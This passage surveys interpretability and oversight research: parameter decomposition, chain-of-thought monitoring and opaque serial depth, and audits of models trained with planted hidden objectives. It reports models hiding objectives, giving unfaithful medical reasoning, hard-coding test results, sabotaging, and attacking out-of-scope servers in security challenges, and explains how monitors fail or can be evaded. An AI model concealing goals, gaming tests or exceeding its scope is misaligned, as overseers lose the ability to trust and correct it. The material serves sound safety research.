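They also edited the model through one part, which is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in a smiley. They changed the direction this part writes so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face, which worked with limited side effects. But they had picked an easy case, and ordinary fine-tuning of a small add-on to the same matrix did better when it had 947 examples. With only 10 examples, fine-tuning caused fewer side effects near the emoticons but more elsewhere.

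### Larger models and circuits that never switch off

The researchers call the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" in their forum post announcing VPD, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. An outside test casts doubt on this. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied VPD to one matrix from each of three larger models. They showed a language model four texts on which one part was active and a fifth on which a different part was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

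| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Cao and colleagues' method | 68% | 62% | 57% |

Their method trains the parts to reproduce the matrix's output, without using a training signal from the end of the network. It also ties each part to a feature of the activations that switches the part on and off, but it drops the requirements that the parts sum to the original weights and survive partial removal. The high scores therefore show that each part is active on a recognisable kind of text, but are much weaker evidence about whether the model computes its output using those parts. The developers of the rival method also made the comparison themselves, and each test covered a single matrix.

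Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). This appears to be the largest language model anyone has decomposed throughout. The 67-million-parameter model appears to be the largest whose parts also had to withstand an adversary.

Size may not be the only obstacle, because the method separates mechanisms by when they are needed. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* suggests that the circuits most worth finding, such as those behind a deceptive character trying not to get caught, could be active on a large share of tokens once later training has come to rely on them. A commenter on the LessWrong copy agrees that the method would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if all of them ran on every token, but expects the problem to be much more manageable if they are sometimes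 inactive. Nobody has tested this on a model with a planted deceptive goal.

### Connections that exist only because space is short

Even with the right features or parts, researchers could misread the connections between them. A virtual weight measures how strongly one unit feeds into another through the residual stream. It is the dot product of the direction the first unit writes and the direction the second reads. In the first section's example, music is (1, 0) and French is (−0.5, 0.87). A unit that writes music and a unit that reads French have a virtual weight of −0.5 because the two directions are not perpendicular, even though the model's computation may not depend on any link between music and French.

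Interference weights are connections of this kind that are irrelevant or harmful to what the model does. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for them in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They fitted a transcoder to its MLP and wrote out all 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits.

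In one case, the model has to predict "E" after "IN" in the word ACETYLCHOLINE. The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any next token supports "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only make the prediction worse.

Turner and colleagues measured each weight in two ways. Its helpfulness is the average rise in loss when they remove it. Its effectiveness estimates how much it changes the predicted probabilities, whether for better or worse:

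effectiveness = ½ E[Var*ₚ*(*a*)]

Here *a* lists what the weight adds to each logit, *p* is the model's probability for each token, and E is the average over the text. If the weight affects a single token's logit, the variance is *a*²*p*(1 − *p*). In an invented example, a weight that adds 2 to the logit of a token with probability 0.001 has an effectiveness of about 0.002. A weight that adds only 0.5 to the logit of a token with probability 0.4 has an effectiveness of about 0.03, 15 times as much. "utions" can therefore have the largest weight and almost no effect, because other parts of the model make it so improbable.

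The size of a virtual weight did not reliably predict its effect. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were helpful and made sense, but for one that responds to the ends of French words, the largest weights linked it to Arabic script and were ineffective or harmful. Nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful, while those in the middle of the range of effectiveness were a mix of helpful and harmful.

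Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The remaining 15% is still about 50 million connections, far more than the model's 2.9 million parameters. In a random sample, 48% of the weights helped on average, though many only slightly. Turner and colleagues conclude that better filtering won't make the model sparse and that researchers need a better set of units. They add that parts from parameter decomposition will also interfere with one another.

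### Complete accounts or useful ones

These results bear on a disagreement about what interpretability should aim for. Barez and colleagues list "ambitious" and "pragmatic" interpretability among six research orientations. Researchers on the ambitious side want a complete account of a model's computation, because a partial one can miss the part that matters. The princess example is strong evidence for this, because the six parts produced the right word but left out most of what the model was doing. An auditor using the same method could find a harmless mechanism that is enough to produce a model's answers and overlook a harmful one.

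Bushnaq and colleagues hope that researchers can build a complete explanation of a model by combining robust explanations prompt by prompt. If one set of parts explains the answer to one prompt and another set explains the answer to a second, running both sets together should still give both answers. It is unclear whether the current parts are robust enough for this.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team argues that safety work doesn't need near-complete understanding of a model. The team wants researchers to choose a measurable task that stands in for their eventual goal and to compare their method with simpler ones. In support of this view, methods that explain little about a model are already useful. For example, probes that need little compute can detect attempts to misuse frontier models. Researchers still can't fully explain even a one-layer transformer, and ordinary fine-tuning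 outperformed the emoticon edit once enough examples were available.

The ambitious side can reply that a wrong explanation may still do well on a task. For example, the six-part account scores better on the probability of "her" than the model it is supposed to explain. The pragmatic side can reasonably answer that resistance to adversarial removal is also measurable and could be part of the task. A harder objection to answer is that nobody can design a task around a mechanism they don't suspect. The DeepMind team largely accepts this limit, since it aims to investigate particular incidents, not to prove that a model is aligned.

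In practice, the two sides are closer than their labels suggest. Even an ambitious method may not need to aim for complete resistance to the adversary, since an adversary without limits can exploit noise. Bushnaq and colleagues propose requiring robustness only to the removals and inputs that people will realistically care about. That works well for someone who wants to edit emoticons, but an auditor would also have to include the inputs on which a model acts on a hidden goal, and usually has no way of knowing which those are.

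## Models that reason in written text

Tracing a single prediction through the weights is slow even in a four-layer model. But many current models, called reasoning models, write a chain of thought that anyone can read before they give an answer. It is often thousands of tokens long, and developers search it for signs of misconduct, usually with the help of another model. Models write this text partly because training rewards it, and partly because some reasoning takes more sequential steps than a transformer can perform while producing a single token.

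### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

In a forward pass, which computes one token, results only move up through the layers. Layer 40's output can reach layer 41, at the same position or a later one, but never layer 5. To use a result in earlier layers, the model must write a token, which it then takes as input at the first layer. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the previous step and no shortcut exists, the number of layers limits how many steps the model can take without writing anything. Attention can compare thousands of tokens at once, but this parallel work hardly raises the limit.

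At Google DeepMind, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, made this argument precise. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path of computation between two points at which people can read what passes through. They measure length in simple operations with at most two inputs. Adding up *n* numbers takes about log₂ *n* steps, because a computer can add many pairs at the same time. Their smallest example is a network with one input, two layers of four neurons and one output:

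- first layer: 1 multiplication + 1 nonlinear function = 2
- second layer: 1 multiplication + 2 rounds of addition + 1 nonlinear function = 4
- output: 1 multiplication + 2 rounds of addition = 3

Its depth is therefore at most 9. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, the bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens. At the maximum length, this is 11,662. The bound for the 1-billion-parameter version is 4,490, so a model with 27 times the parameters has a bound only 2.6 times as high.

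These figures are upper bounds, since a shallower circuit might compute the same function. They also count single additions and multiplications, so they don't translate into a number of thoughts and are more useful for comparing architectures. Under widely believed conjectures in complexity theory, some problems, including planning, probably have no shallow solution in general. This matters for safety because a model that had to work out a long and unfamiliar plan would then have to write some of it down.

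### What a model must write and what it may write

In July 2025, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google and elsewhere published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper on using this text for oversight. They describe a monitor as an automated system that reads a model's reasoning and flags anything suspicious, so that the developer can block the response, replace it or look more closely. They call this opportunity for oversight new and fragile.

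In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk on the paper, Korbak (2025) gives two reasons why monitoring can work. Transformers have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, and models are bad at leaving information out of their reasoning even when told to.

Tasks that a model can't do without writing provide better evidence, because the text must carry part of the computation that led to the answer. If the model could have done the task without writing, the text may be accurate, or it may be a plausible story about a decision the model reached in some other way. Some of what models write seems to have little effect, such as the statements of test awareness that Knecht and colleagues inserted or deleted.

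A model needs to reason in text only when a task is hard for it, and many harmful acts are easy. It could delete a file or overstate a result without writing down why, because neither takes a long calculation. When the model does need to reason in text, the information must pass through that text, but people may still misunderstand it.

### How researchers measure monitorability

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores the text on legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the text contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. A language model does the scoring, and the researchers checked it on chains of thought they had deliberately made worse. Several frontier models of the time scored high on legibility and coverage when tested on difficult benchmarks.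 High scores don't establish faithfulness, because a complete and readable argument may not be the one the model used. Emmons and colleagues say that their method doesn't replace stress tests with models that try to evade a monitor.

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, come closer to testing faithfulness. In their suite, published by OpenAI in December 2025, one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The researchers know the correct answer from other evidence. The suite contains three kinds of test:

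- Intervention: the researchers change something, for example by adding a hint to the prompt, and the monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the answer.
- Process: a problem has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to tell which steps the model took.
- Outcome: the model's output has a property that software can check, such as cheating on a coding task, and the monitor has to predict it.

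The score combines the share of real cases the monitor catches (the true positive rate) with the share of innocent cases it clears (the true negative rate):

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 80% of the real cases and clears 90% of the innocent ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no innocent cases, and random guessing scores 0.25 at best. The score depends on the monitor as well as the text, since a better monitor may find evidence that a weaker one missed.

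In these tests, monitors that read the reasoning generally do much better than those that see only actions and final answers, and longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor.

### Reasoning in vectors and in loops

Some architectures let a model reason without writing out its steps. In COCONUT, a design Meta published in 2024, the model feeds the final vector from one forward pass directly into the next, without choosing a token. A vector of thousands of numbers can carry far more information than one word. A looped transformer instead runs the same block of layers several times before it writes each token.

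To compare such designs, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, define which intermediate steps count as readable. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), a step counts if it outputs only tokens whose meanings the model learned from human-made material such as text or code. Tokens with newly invented meanings don't count, even though they look like words. For a standard transformer, the resulting depth is roughly

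layers × (4 log₂ width + log₂ tokens + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. Take an invented model with 60 layers, a residual stream of 8,192 numbers and a context of 131,072 tokens. Each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86.

| Design | What passes between steps | Depth without readable text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Text | 5,160 |
| Whole transformer looped twice | Vectors within one token's computation | 10,320 |
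| 1,000 steps of reasoning in vectors | Vectors from one forward pass to the next | 5,160,000 |

No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 on this measure. Depth has grown slowly in recent years, so Redwood Research considers even a doubling through loops equivalent to years of normal growth.

Developers can calculate this depth before training starts, which helps them decide what to build. But it doesn't account for how training changes the text, so it stays the same even if reinforcement learning turns a model's reasoning into gibberish. A low depth therefore shows that long reasoning has to pass through text, but not that the text is still clear.

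Looping is attractive because it adds depth without adding weights. 凤凰网's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Google research in which a model that looped a few layers several times did nearly as well on a range of reasoning tasks as an ordinary model with as many layers as the looped model ran in total. It also reports that a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters matched one with 50 billion. Comparing parameter counts makes looping look more efficient than it is. Each extra loop takes about as much arithmetic as running the same number of new layers, so the clearest saving is in memory.

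People have decoded some of these hidden steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention the logit lens, which applies the model's unembedding to an intermediate vector and lists the words that vector would favour. This might be enough to read vector thoughts if they stay close to words. The most relevant test so far involves DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model that refines a passage over several rounds and passes vectors as well as text between rounds. Engels and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, argue in a 2026 paper that they can often work out what these vectors encode, but nobody has shown that such methods can recover a long hidden plan. Redwood Research welcomes this kind of work but predicts that it will become less effective in larger models and won't fully replace readable reasoning.

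### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Training can also make the text less truthful without any change in architecture. If a grader penalises any mention of cheating in the reasoning, the model may keep cheating and stop mentioning it. Training a model against Steerling's concepts carries the same risk.

*An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), says the company has tried to keep to a rule of not supervising the reasoning process. Reinforcement learning rewards the results, and the graders don't judge the chain of thought, so training doesn't directly reward hiding anything in it. OpenAI also hid the chain of thought from users of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, mainly to avoid later pressure to make it look good.

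The protection is incomplete because, as Pachocki acknowledges, the rule doesn't make a model write down bad tendencies that it can act on without reasoning. He also says that OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on this kind of monitoring, for three reasons. Reasoning is now mixed with messages to people, other models and software tools, many of which OpenAI has to supervise. Models are getting better at controlling their own reasoning. They are also becoming much more capable without writing out their reasoning.

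### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from the suite by Guan and colleagues, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. Astra scored lower at most lengths when the monitor saw only the reasoning or saw everything, but higher when it saw only actions and answers. Part of that gain is real, because Astra's final answers more often mentioned the hint they relied on, but part only reflects a sabotage test in which Astra was worse than Sol at hiding what it had done.

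Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty or nearly so, and the gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more. In two groups of tests, the gap remained even with longer reasoning. One group used health questions in which the researchers added a patient's opinion to the prompt. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning was unfaithful, giving what looked like an independent medical justification.

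OpenAI also measured controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about the form or content of its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. A low score is good news, since a model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't shape it to mislead a monitor either. For reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, the success rates were:

| Model | Instructions followed |
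|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Astra can also complete much longer tasks without written reasoning. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of these tasks, measured by how long they take people, may have grown about tenfold. This weakens the argument from necessity, because fewer tasks now require written reasoning. However, OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text.

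The cause is disputed. Press reports claimed that Astra uses a looped architecture. In a reply quoted by 凤凰网, Pachocki said that OpenAI's most advanced models, including Astra, are at most about twice as deep as GPT-4. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain the rise in controllability, and fairly confident that graders put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear but says the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. These positions are compatible because OpenAI's statement about architecture, as worded, covers only controllability, and extra depth could still have improved what Astra does without writing. Outsiders can't settle the matter without details of the architecture.

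OpenAI justifies the release by pointing out that Astra broke fewer rules than Sol in its alignment tests. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, the monitor flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. But OpenAI says it identified misconduct in these tasks by judging the chain of thought, which has become less informative, so some of the drop could reflect missed cases. Tests based on actions avoid this problem. In one, the models could cheat on very hard security challenges by attacking a server outside the task. Without production safeguards, Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra in none.

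### What would make the text usable evidence

Before relying on written reasoning to detect a kind of misconduct, a developer would have to show that the model needs that reasoning to carry out the misconduct. The developer could test this by having the model attempt the same sabotage or deception with its reasoning switched off. If the model still succeeds, a chain of thought that shows no misconduct is weak evidence that there was none. A result for one model wouldn't carry over to the next, as the jump from Sol to Astra shows.

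The text would also have to affect what the model does. Researchers can test this by changing a reason partway through a chain of thought and seeing whether the action changes too. The Astra system card describes a case where this matters for judging a model's aims. The AI Security Institute found that, in simulated security challenges, Astra often considered which targets were in scope and then attacked out-of-scope ones anyway. In its reasoning, Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, but the institute can't yet tell whether this thought influenced the attacks. If it did, the attacks would be much weaker evidence of what Astra would do to real systems.

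Finally, monitors would have to detect goals that researchers have planted in models. The test would have to include some models that can pursue their goal with little or no writing, and failing to flag a model would count as a miss even if its chain of thought were empty. If monitors did well only on models that write at length, developers would need other evidence about the rest, such as readings of their activations.

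## Audits of models with planted hidden objectives

If an audit of an ordinary model finds no hidden objective, nobody can tell whether the audit missed one. Researchers therefore train a flaw into a model and count how often auditors find it. They call such a model a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies used in biology labs.

The planted flaw has to affect the model's behavior, and the model must not reveal it when asked. If asking the model is enough to reveal the flaw, finding it is little evidence that the auditor's method works.

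### A blind game with four teams

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published a blind auditing game, in which teams examined a model without knowing what was wrong with it. During training, a network called the reward model scores answers as a stand-in for human judgement. The audited model's hidden objective was to give whatever answers the reward model would score highly, whether or not they were good. The researchers included documents describing this behaviour in its training, then trained it further not to reveal the objective.

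Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. The teams had several techniques, and Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, credit the discovery to sparse autoencoder features. These features can provide clues that are missing from the model's answers. For example, if a feature for reward models were active while the model wrote a recipe, a team would have good reason to investigate why.

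The game also produced a technique that doesn't require access to activations. Training a model not to reveal its objective mostly affects what it writes as the assistant, so an auditor can have it write the user's next message instead. That message may contain things the assistant has learned not to mention.

The result covers one model with one objective, and the same people can't repeat the game once they know the answer, but researchers can run AI agents on it as often as they like. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's game to an investigator agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. In one run, the agent used interpretability to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this. But the agent rarely solved the game fully. TAO Daily's press report, *Anthropic unveils ‘auditing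 agents’ to test for AI misalignment*, puts its success rate at 10–13% of runs, or 42% when the researchers pooled many investigations.

### AuditBench: 56 models that don't confess

Sheshadri and colleagues extended the game to 56 models. They had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 and trained each version to show one of 14 behaviours. Some, such as constant flattery, appear in almost every conversation, while others depend on the situation. One version gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. Another slightly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and a third hard-codes the expected results when a programming task is impossible.

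Each behaviour exists in four models, which combine two ways of planting it with two ways of hiding it. To plant a behaviour, the researchers used one of these sets of data:

- Demonstrations: 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- Documents: 40,000 invented texts about evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour.

At this stage the models often confessed when asked. An automated red team therefore searched for prompts that drew out confessions, and a language model rewrote the answers to remove them. Half of the models learned to imitate the rewritten answers, while the other half learned with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which also penalises the original confessions. KTO suppressed confessions more effectively. Models trained on documents still confessed more readily than those trained on demonstrations.

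The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the target and, in most configurations, use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for every combination of target and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
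|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Text completion has the model continue raw text without the chat format. Prefilling forces the model to start its answer with words the auditor chose. The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts for the tool and returns all the results at once. Petri is an earlier auditing agent that produces conversations for the investigator to read. Honesty steering adds a direction to the model's activations that should make it more honest.

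Tools that read or change activations did worse than the best black-box tools. The strongest activation-based tools were activation oracles (language models trained to describe activations in words) and a steering vector based on confessions. Each beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Autoencoder features and the logit lens added little.

Success rates differed widely between targets, which the averages don't show. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained with documents and imitation, but in only 22.2% on models trained with demonstrations and KTO. On the latter, nine of twelve tools scored below ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

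Text completion with the helper reached 86.6% on models trained with documents and imitation, and 82.6% on those trained with documents and KTO. A model that has learned from thousands of documents about PRISM-4 may well produce another one when it continues raw text, so much of the success of the benchmark's best tool comes from the material the researchers used to plant the flaw. A flaw that developed in ordinary training might leave no such documents to recover.

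### When useful evidence doesn't help the agent

While developing their tools, Sheshadri and colleagues quickly tested whether each tool's output contained information about the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often did not improve the full investigation. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and trace it to three problems.

Agents often don't make good use of their tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. When the agent could prefill the model's response, it often supplied opening words that the model would probably have written anyway.

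A noisy tool can also distract agents from better ideas. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them used those questions to pursue suspicions taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents without Petri almost never raised. Honesty steering made targets admit to misalignment they didn't have, and agents then followed these false leads.

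Finally, the agent has to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. On the model that hard-codes test results, the autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was close to the answer, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. It did better on a model with a bias against AI regulation. Features related to AI governance prompted it to ask about specific policies, and its success rose from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16. However, the researchers had used this model and 11 others to develop their tools, so the improvement might be smaller on a new model.

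A low score may therefore reflect the agent more than the tool. Anthropic's original game fits this reading, since most human teams solved it but the first agent failed in most runs. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve.

### Reading the model or getting it to talk

A white-box tool can also get credit for information the auditor could have obtained without it. If the right prompt gets a model to explain its decisions, any tool that leads the auditor to that prompt will appear to work. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) removed this ambiguity by controlling their models' descriptions of themselves.

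One experiment used 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, trained to make yes-or-no decisions such as whether to buy a car. Every input lists ten fields, such as colour and horsepower, and the hidden rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of them. A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned to give a confident explanation based on entirely different fields, and a third learned no explanation.

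An agent then saw ten of the model's decisions, plus one tool's output for the same ten inputs, and had to predict the model's other decisions. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Extra information | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
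| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked best. Otherwise, only gradients and relevance patching, a related but more elaborate method, gave a reliable improvement. A gradient measures how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if part of the input changed slightly.

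Zhong and colleagues investigated why the other tools failed. The field a score belonged to explained 47% of the variation in logit lens scores, and whether the rule used that field explained only another 2%. For relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%. The logit lens mostly showed what the input was about rather than what the model based its decision on.

Even the successful tools' scores may depend less on the model's internals than the table suggests. Without looking inside the model, a simple program that took a vote among decision trees consistent with the ten examples scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three columns. The program had an advantage because it was built on the correct assumption that the rule was a tree, but an agent that reasoned better about the examples might also close part of the gap.

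### The same flaw, planted seven ways

AuditBench's models differ in how strongly they show their behaviours, so some may be easier to audit because the flaw is more obvious. To control for this, Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless quirks in two models with about a billion parameters each: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that each produced the quirk about equally often.

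One method tried to imitate how a quirk might develop naturally. OLMo 2, one of the two models, has fully public training data, so Szablewski and colleagues were able to repeat its direct preference optimisation (DPO) stage, which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. They altered some of the data to fit the quirk, instead of adding a separate round of training at the end. They also trained 96 "students", ordinary models that learned a quirk only by imitating the answers of a model that already had it.

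Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original trained models but 16.3% in students. The rate was 5.6% for students of DPO-trained models and 10.8% for models whose original training stage included the altered data. All of these models showed their quirks to a similar degree, so an auditor watching their behaviour would have had about the same chance of identifying the quirk in each.

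The other results are hard to generalize from. The ranking of training methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Earlier work had recommended mixing unrelated text into the training data to make quirks less conspicuous. This lowered the oracles' accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Chance probably doesn't explain the variation, because shuffling the order of the training data changed little, but the researchers checked this only for the cake quirk.

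Most of the best results also required comparing the model with a version from before the quirk was planted. Someone auditing a frontier model often can't make this comparison, because there may be no earlier version known to be free of the flaw.

### Damage that comes with the flaw

Training can also harm the rest of the model. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue that a model organism should retain its base model's knowledge, converse normally, and show no obvious marks of the training in its reasoning text or activations.

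Wang and colleagues checked 80 of the Pando models and found that chat quality had dropped to 86% of the base model's. The models' reasoning text averaged only 47% of the maximum score for resemblance to the base model's. Retraining all 80 with DPO on the same hidden rules undid much of the damage, and the logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. Among 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens also worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Some of the failures in Pando may therefore come from damage to the models rather than from the logit lens.

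But training can also make a flaw too easy to find. In the same 19 models, training on documents about cakes left traces in the activations that pointed to cakes even on unrelated text. One tool may miss a flaw because of damage while another finds it because of leftover traces, so no fixed adjustment can correct the scores.

The effect is irregular in a new set of medical models. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, treat young patients more aggressively, or give Asian patients lower doses, and an agent audited 163 versions. Bias-related words appeared more often in the activations of race-biased models that had kept more medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49), but less often in those of gender-biased models that had kept better chat quality (−0.40).

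Wang and colleagues recommend DPO over plain imitation, and they also move the trained weights part of the way back to the original ones:

new weights = (1 − *q*) × original + *q* × trained

In one age-biased model, setting *q* to 0.8 left the bias as strong as before while restoring some of the lost abilities. At 0.6 and below, the bias became too weak.

This makes a model organism resemble its base model, but a naturally misaligned model might not. An objective that formed over a long period of reinforcement learning could affect much more of the network than a quirk added afterwards. That could make it harder to isolate in the activations, or easier to notice because it influenced so many decisions. Naturally misaligned models may also not conceal their objectives, whereas AuditBench's models were trained to. All these studies compare planted flaws with other planted flaws, so they can't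 show whether natural ones are easier or harder to find.

### A plan for auditing by conversation

Most of these agents report a suspected fault but don't correct it. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) proposes a system that would do both, under the direction of someone who knows the subject but not how neural networks work. Its main example is a doctor whose AI assistant advises against surgery for a 72-year-old. The agenda divides the work into eight research questions.

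| Group | Question | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 1. Hypothesis generation | The doctor asks why |
| Understanding | 2. Localisation | The system looks for the parts responsible |
| Understanding | 3. Hypothesis testing | The system checks its interpretation |
| Translation | 4. Explanation in the expert's terms | The doctor reads the reasons |
| Correction | 5. Targeted intervention | The doctor asks for a change |
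| Correction | 6. Verification | The system checks the change |
| Safety | 7. Hallucination detection | Ongoing monitoring |
| Safety | 8. Robustness | Long-term safety |

A neuron that is active for this patient might represent old age, medical risk in general, or any number above 50. To find out, the system would test it on a young patient with many risk factors and an old one with few. The difference matters because removing a neuron that represents risk would also remove legitimate medical reasoning. If the test pointed to age, the system would tell the doctor that age had outweighed the patient's good clinical signs. If the doctor objected, an agent would choose a way to change the weights permanently.

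The system would read activations using an "investigator", a language model trained to answer questions about them. If hair colour had influenced a recommendation, training would adjust the assistant's weights until the investigator answered "no" when asked about hair colour. In Barez's example, the system then verifies the correction by asking the investigator again. This is a weak check because, as with Steerling's concepts, a model trained against a detector may only learn to evade it. A safer check would be to give the assistant two patient records that differ only in hair colour and compare its recommendations.

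Barez calls this a proposed agenda, and his project page, Foresight Institute's *Fazl Barez* (2026), also describes it as something to be built. Many of the parts exist, including the activation readers and the methods for tracing circuits and editing weights. AuditBench suggests that the first question may be among the hardest, since its agents often had good evidence but still didn't think of the right hypothesis. Barez plans to evaluate the first three questions partly on artificial cases with known answers, so the doubts about planted flaws apply to his results too.

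### What a clean audit is worth

To interpret an audit that finds nothing, we need an estimate of how likely a hidden objective was before the audit. Suppose the probability was 10%, and the audit finds 70% of hidden objectives and never raises a false alarm. Of 1,000 such models, 100 have a hidden objective. The audit finds 70 of these and misses 30, and it clears the 900 models without one. Of the 930 models with a clean result, 30 have a hidden objective, so a clean result lowers the probability from 10% to about 3.2%.

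In general, if *p* is the probability beforehand, *s* the share of hidden objectives the audit finds and *f* the share of innocent models it flags, the probability after a clean audit is

*p*(1 − *s*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

The fall from 10% to about 3% depends on the 70% carrying over from planted objectives to whatever the audited model might have. With the same 10% beforehand and no false alarms, other detection rates give:

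| Share of hidden objectives found | Probability after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 86.6% (AuditBench's best tool on its easiest targets) | 1.5% |
| 70% | 3.2% |
| 22.2% (average on its hardest targets) | 8.0% |
| 0% | 10% |

Even the AuditBench figures are probably too favourable for this purpose. The investigator had ten guesses and knew that every model had a planted behaviour. A real auditor has to decide whether there is anything to find, and would raise many false alarms by reporting ten suspicions about every model.

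Three of the four teams in Anthropic's game succeeded, but that doesn't provide the 70% either. All four teams examined the same model, so the result shows how often teams find that one objective, while the calculation requires the share of different objectives that an audit would find.

Evidence on false alarms is even scarcer. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that researchers at Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. These samples are too small to estimate error rates reliably. An audit that detects 37% of sabotaging models would catch all three about 5% of the time, and one that wrongly flags 78% of harmless models would clear both about as often. The sabotaging models also had not been trained to hide what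 they were doing.

Repeating the audit may help less than it seems, because an audit tends to miss the same things each time. With chat alone, AuditBench's agent found the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs but the habit of deferring to users in only 17. If two audits missed objectives independently, two clean results would reduce the 3.2% to 1.0%. If the 70% is instead an average over objectives the audit always finds and objectives it never finds, a second clean result would leave the figure at 3.2%.

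Some flaws may be undetectable by any audit. A forum post, *What progress have we made on automated auditing?*, cites a 2022 proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that, for some classes of model, nobody can detect a planted backdoor even with full access to the weights. The proof concerns models much simpler than transformers. If the same were true of hidden objectives in language models, an audit that found nothing would not make a hidden objective any less likely.

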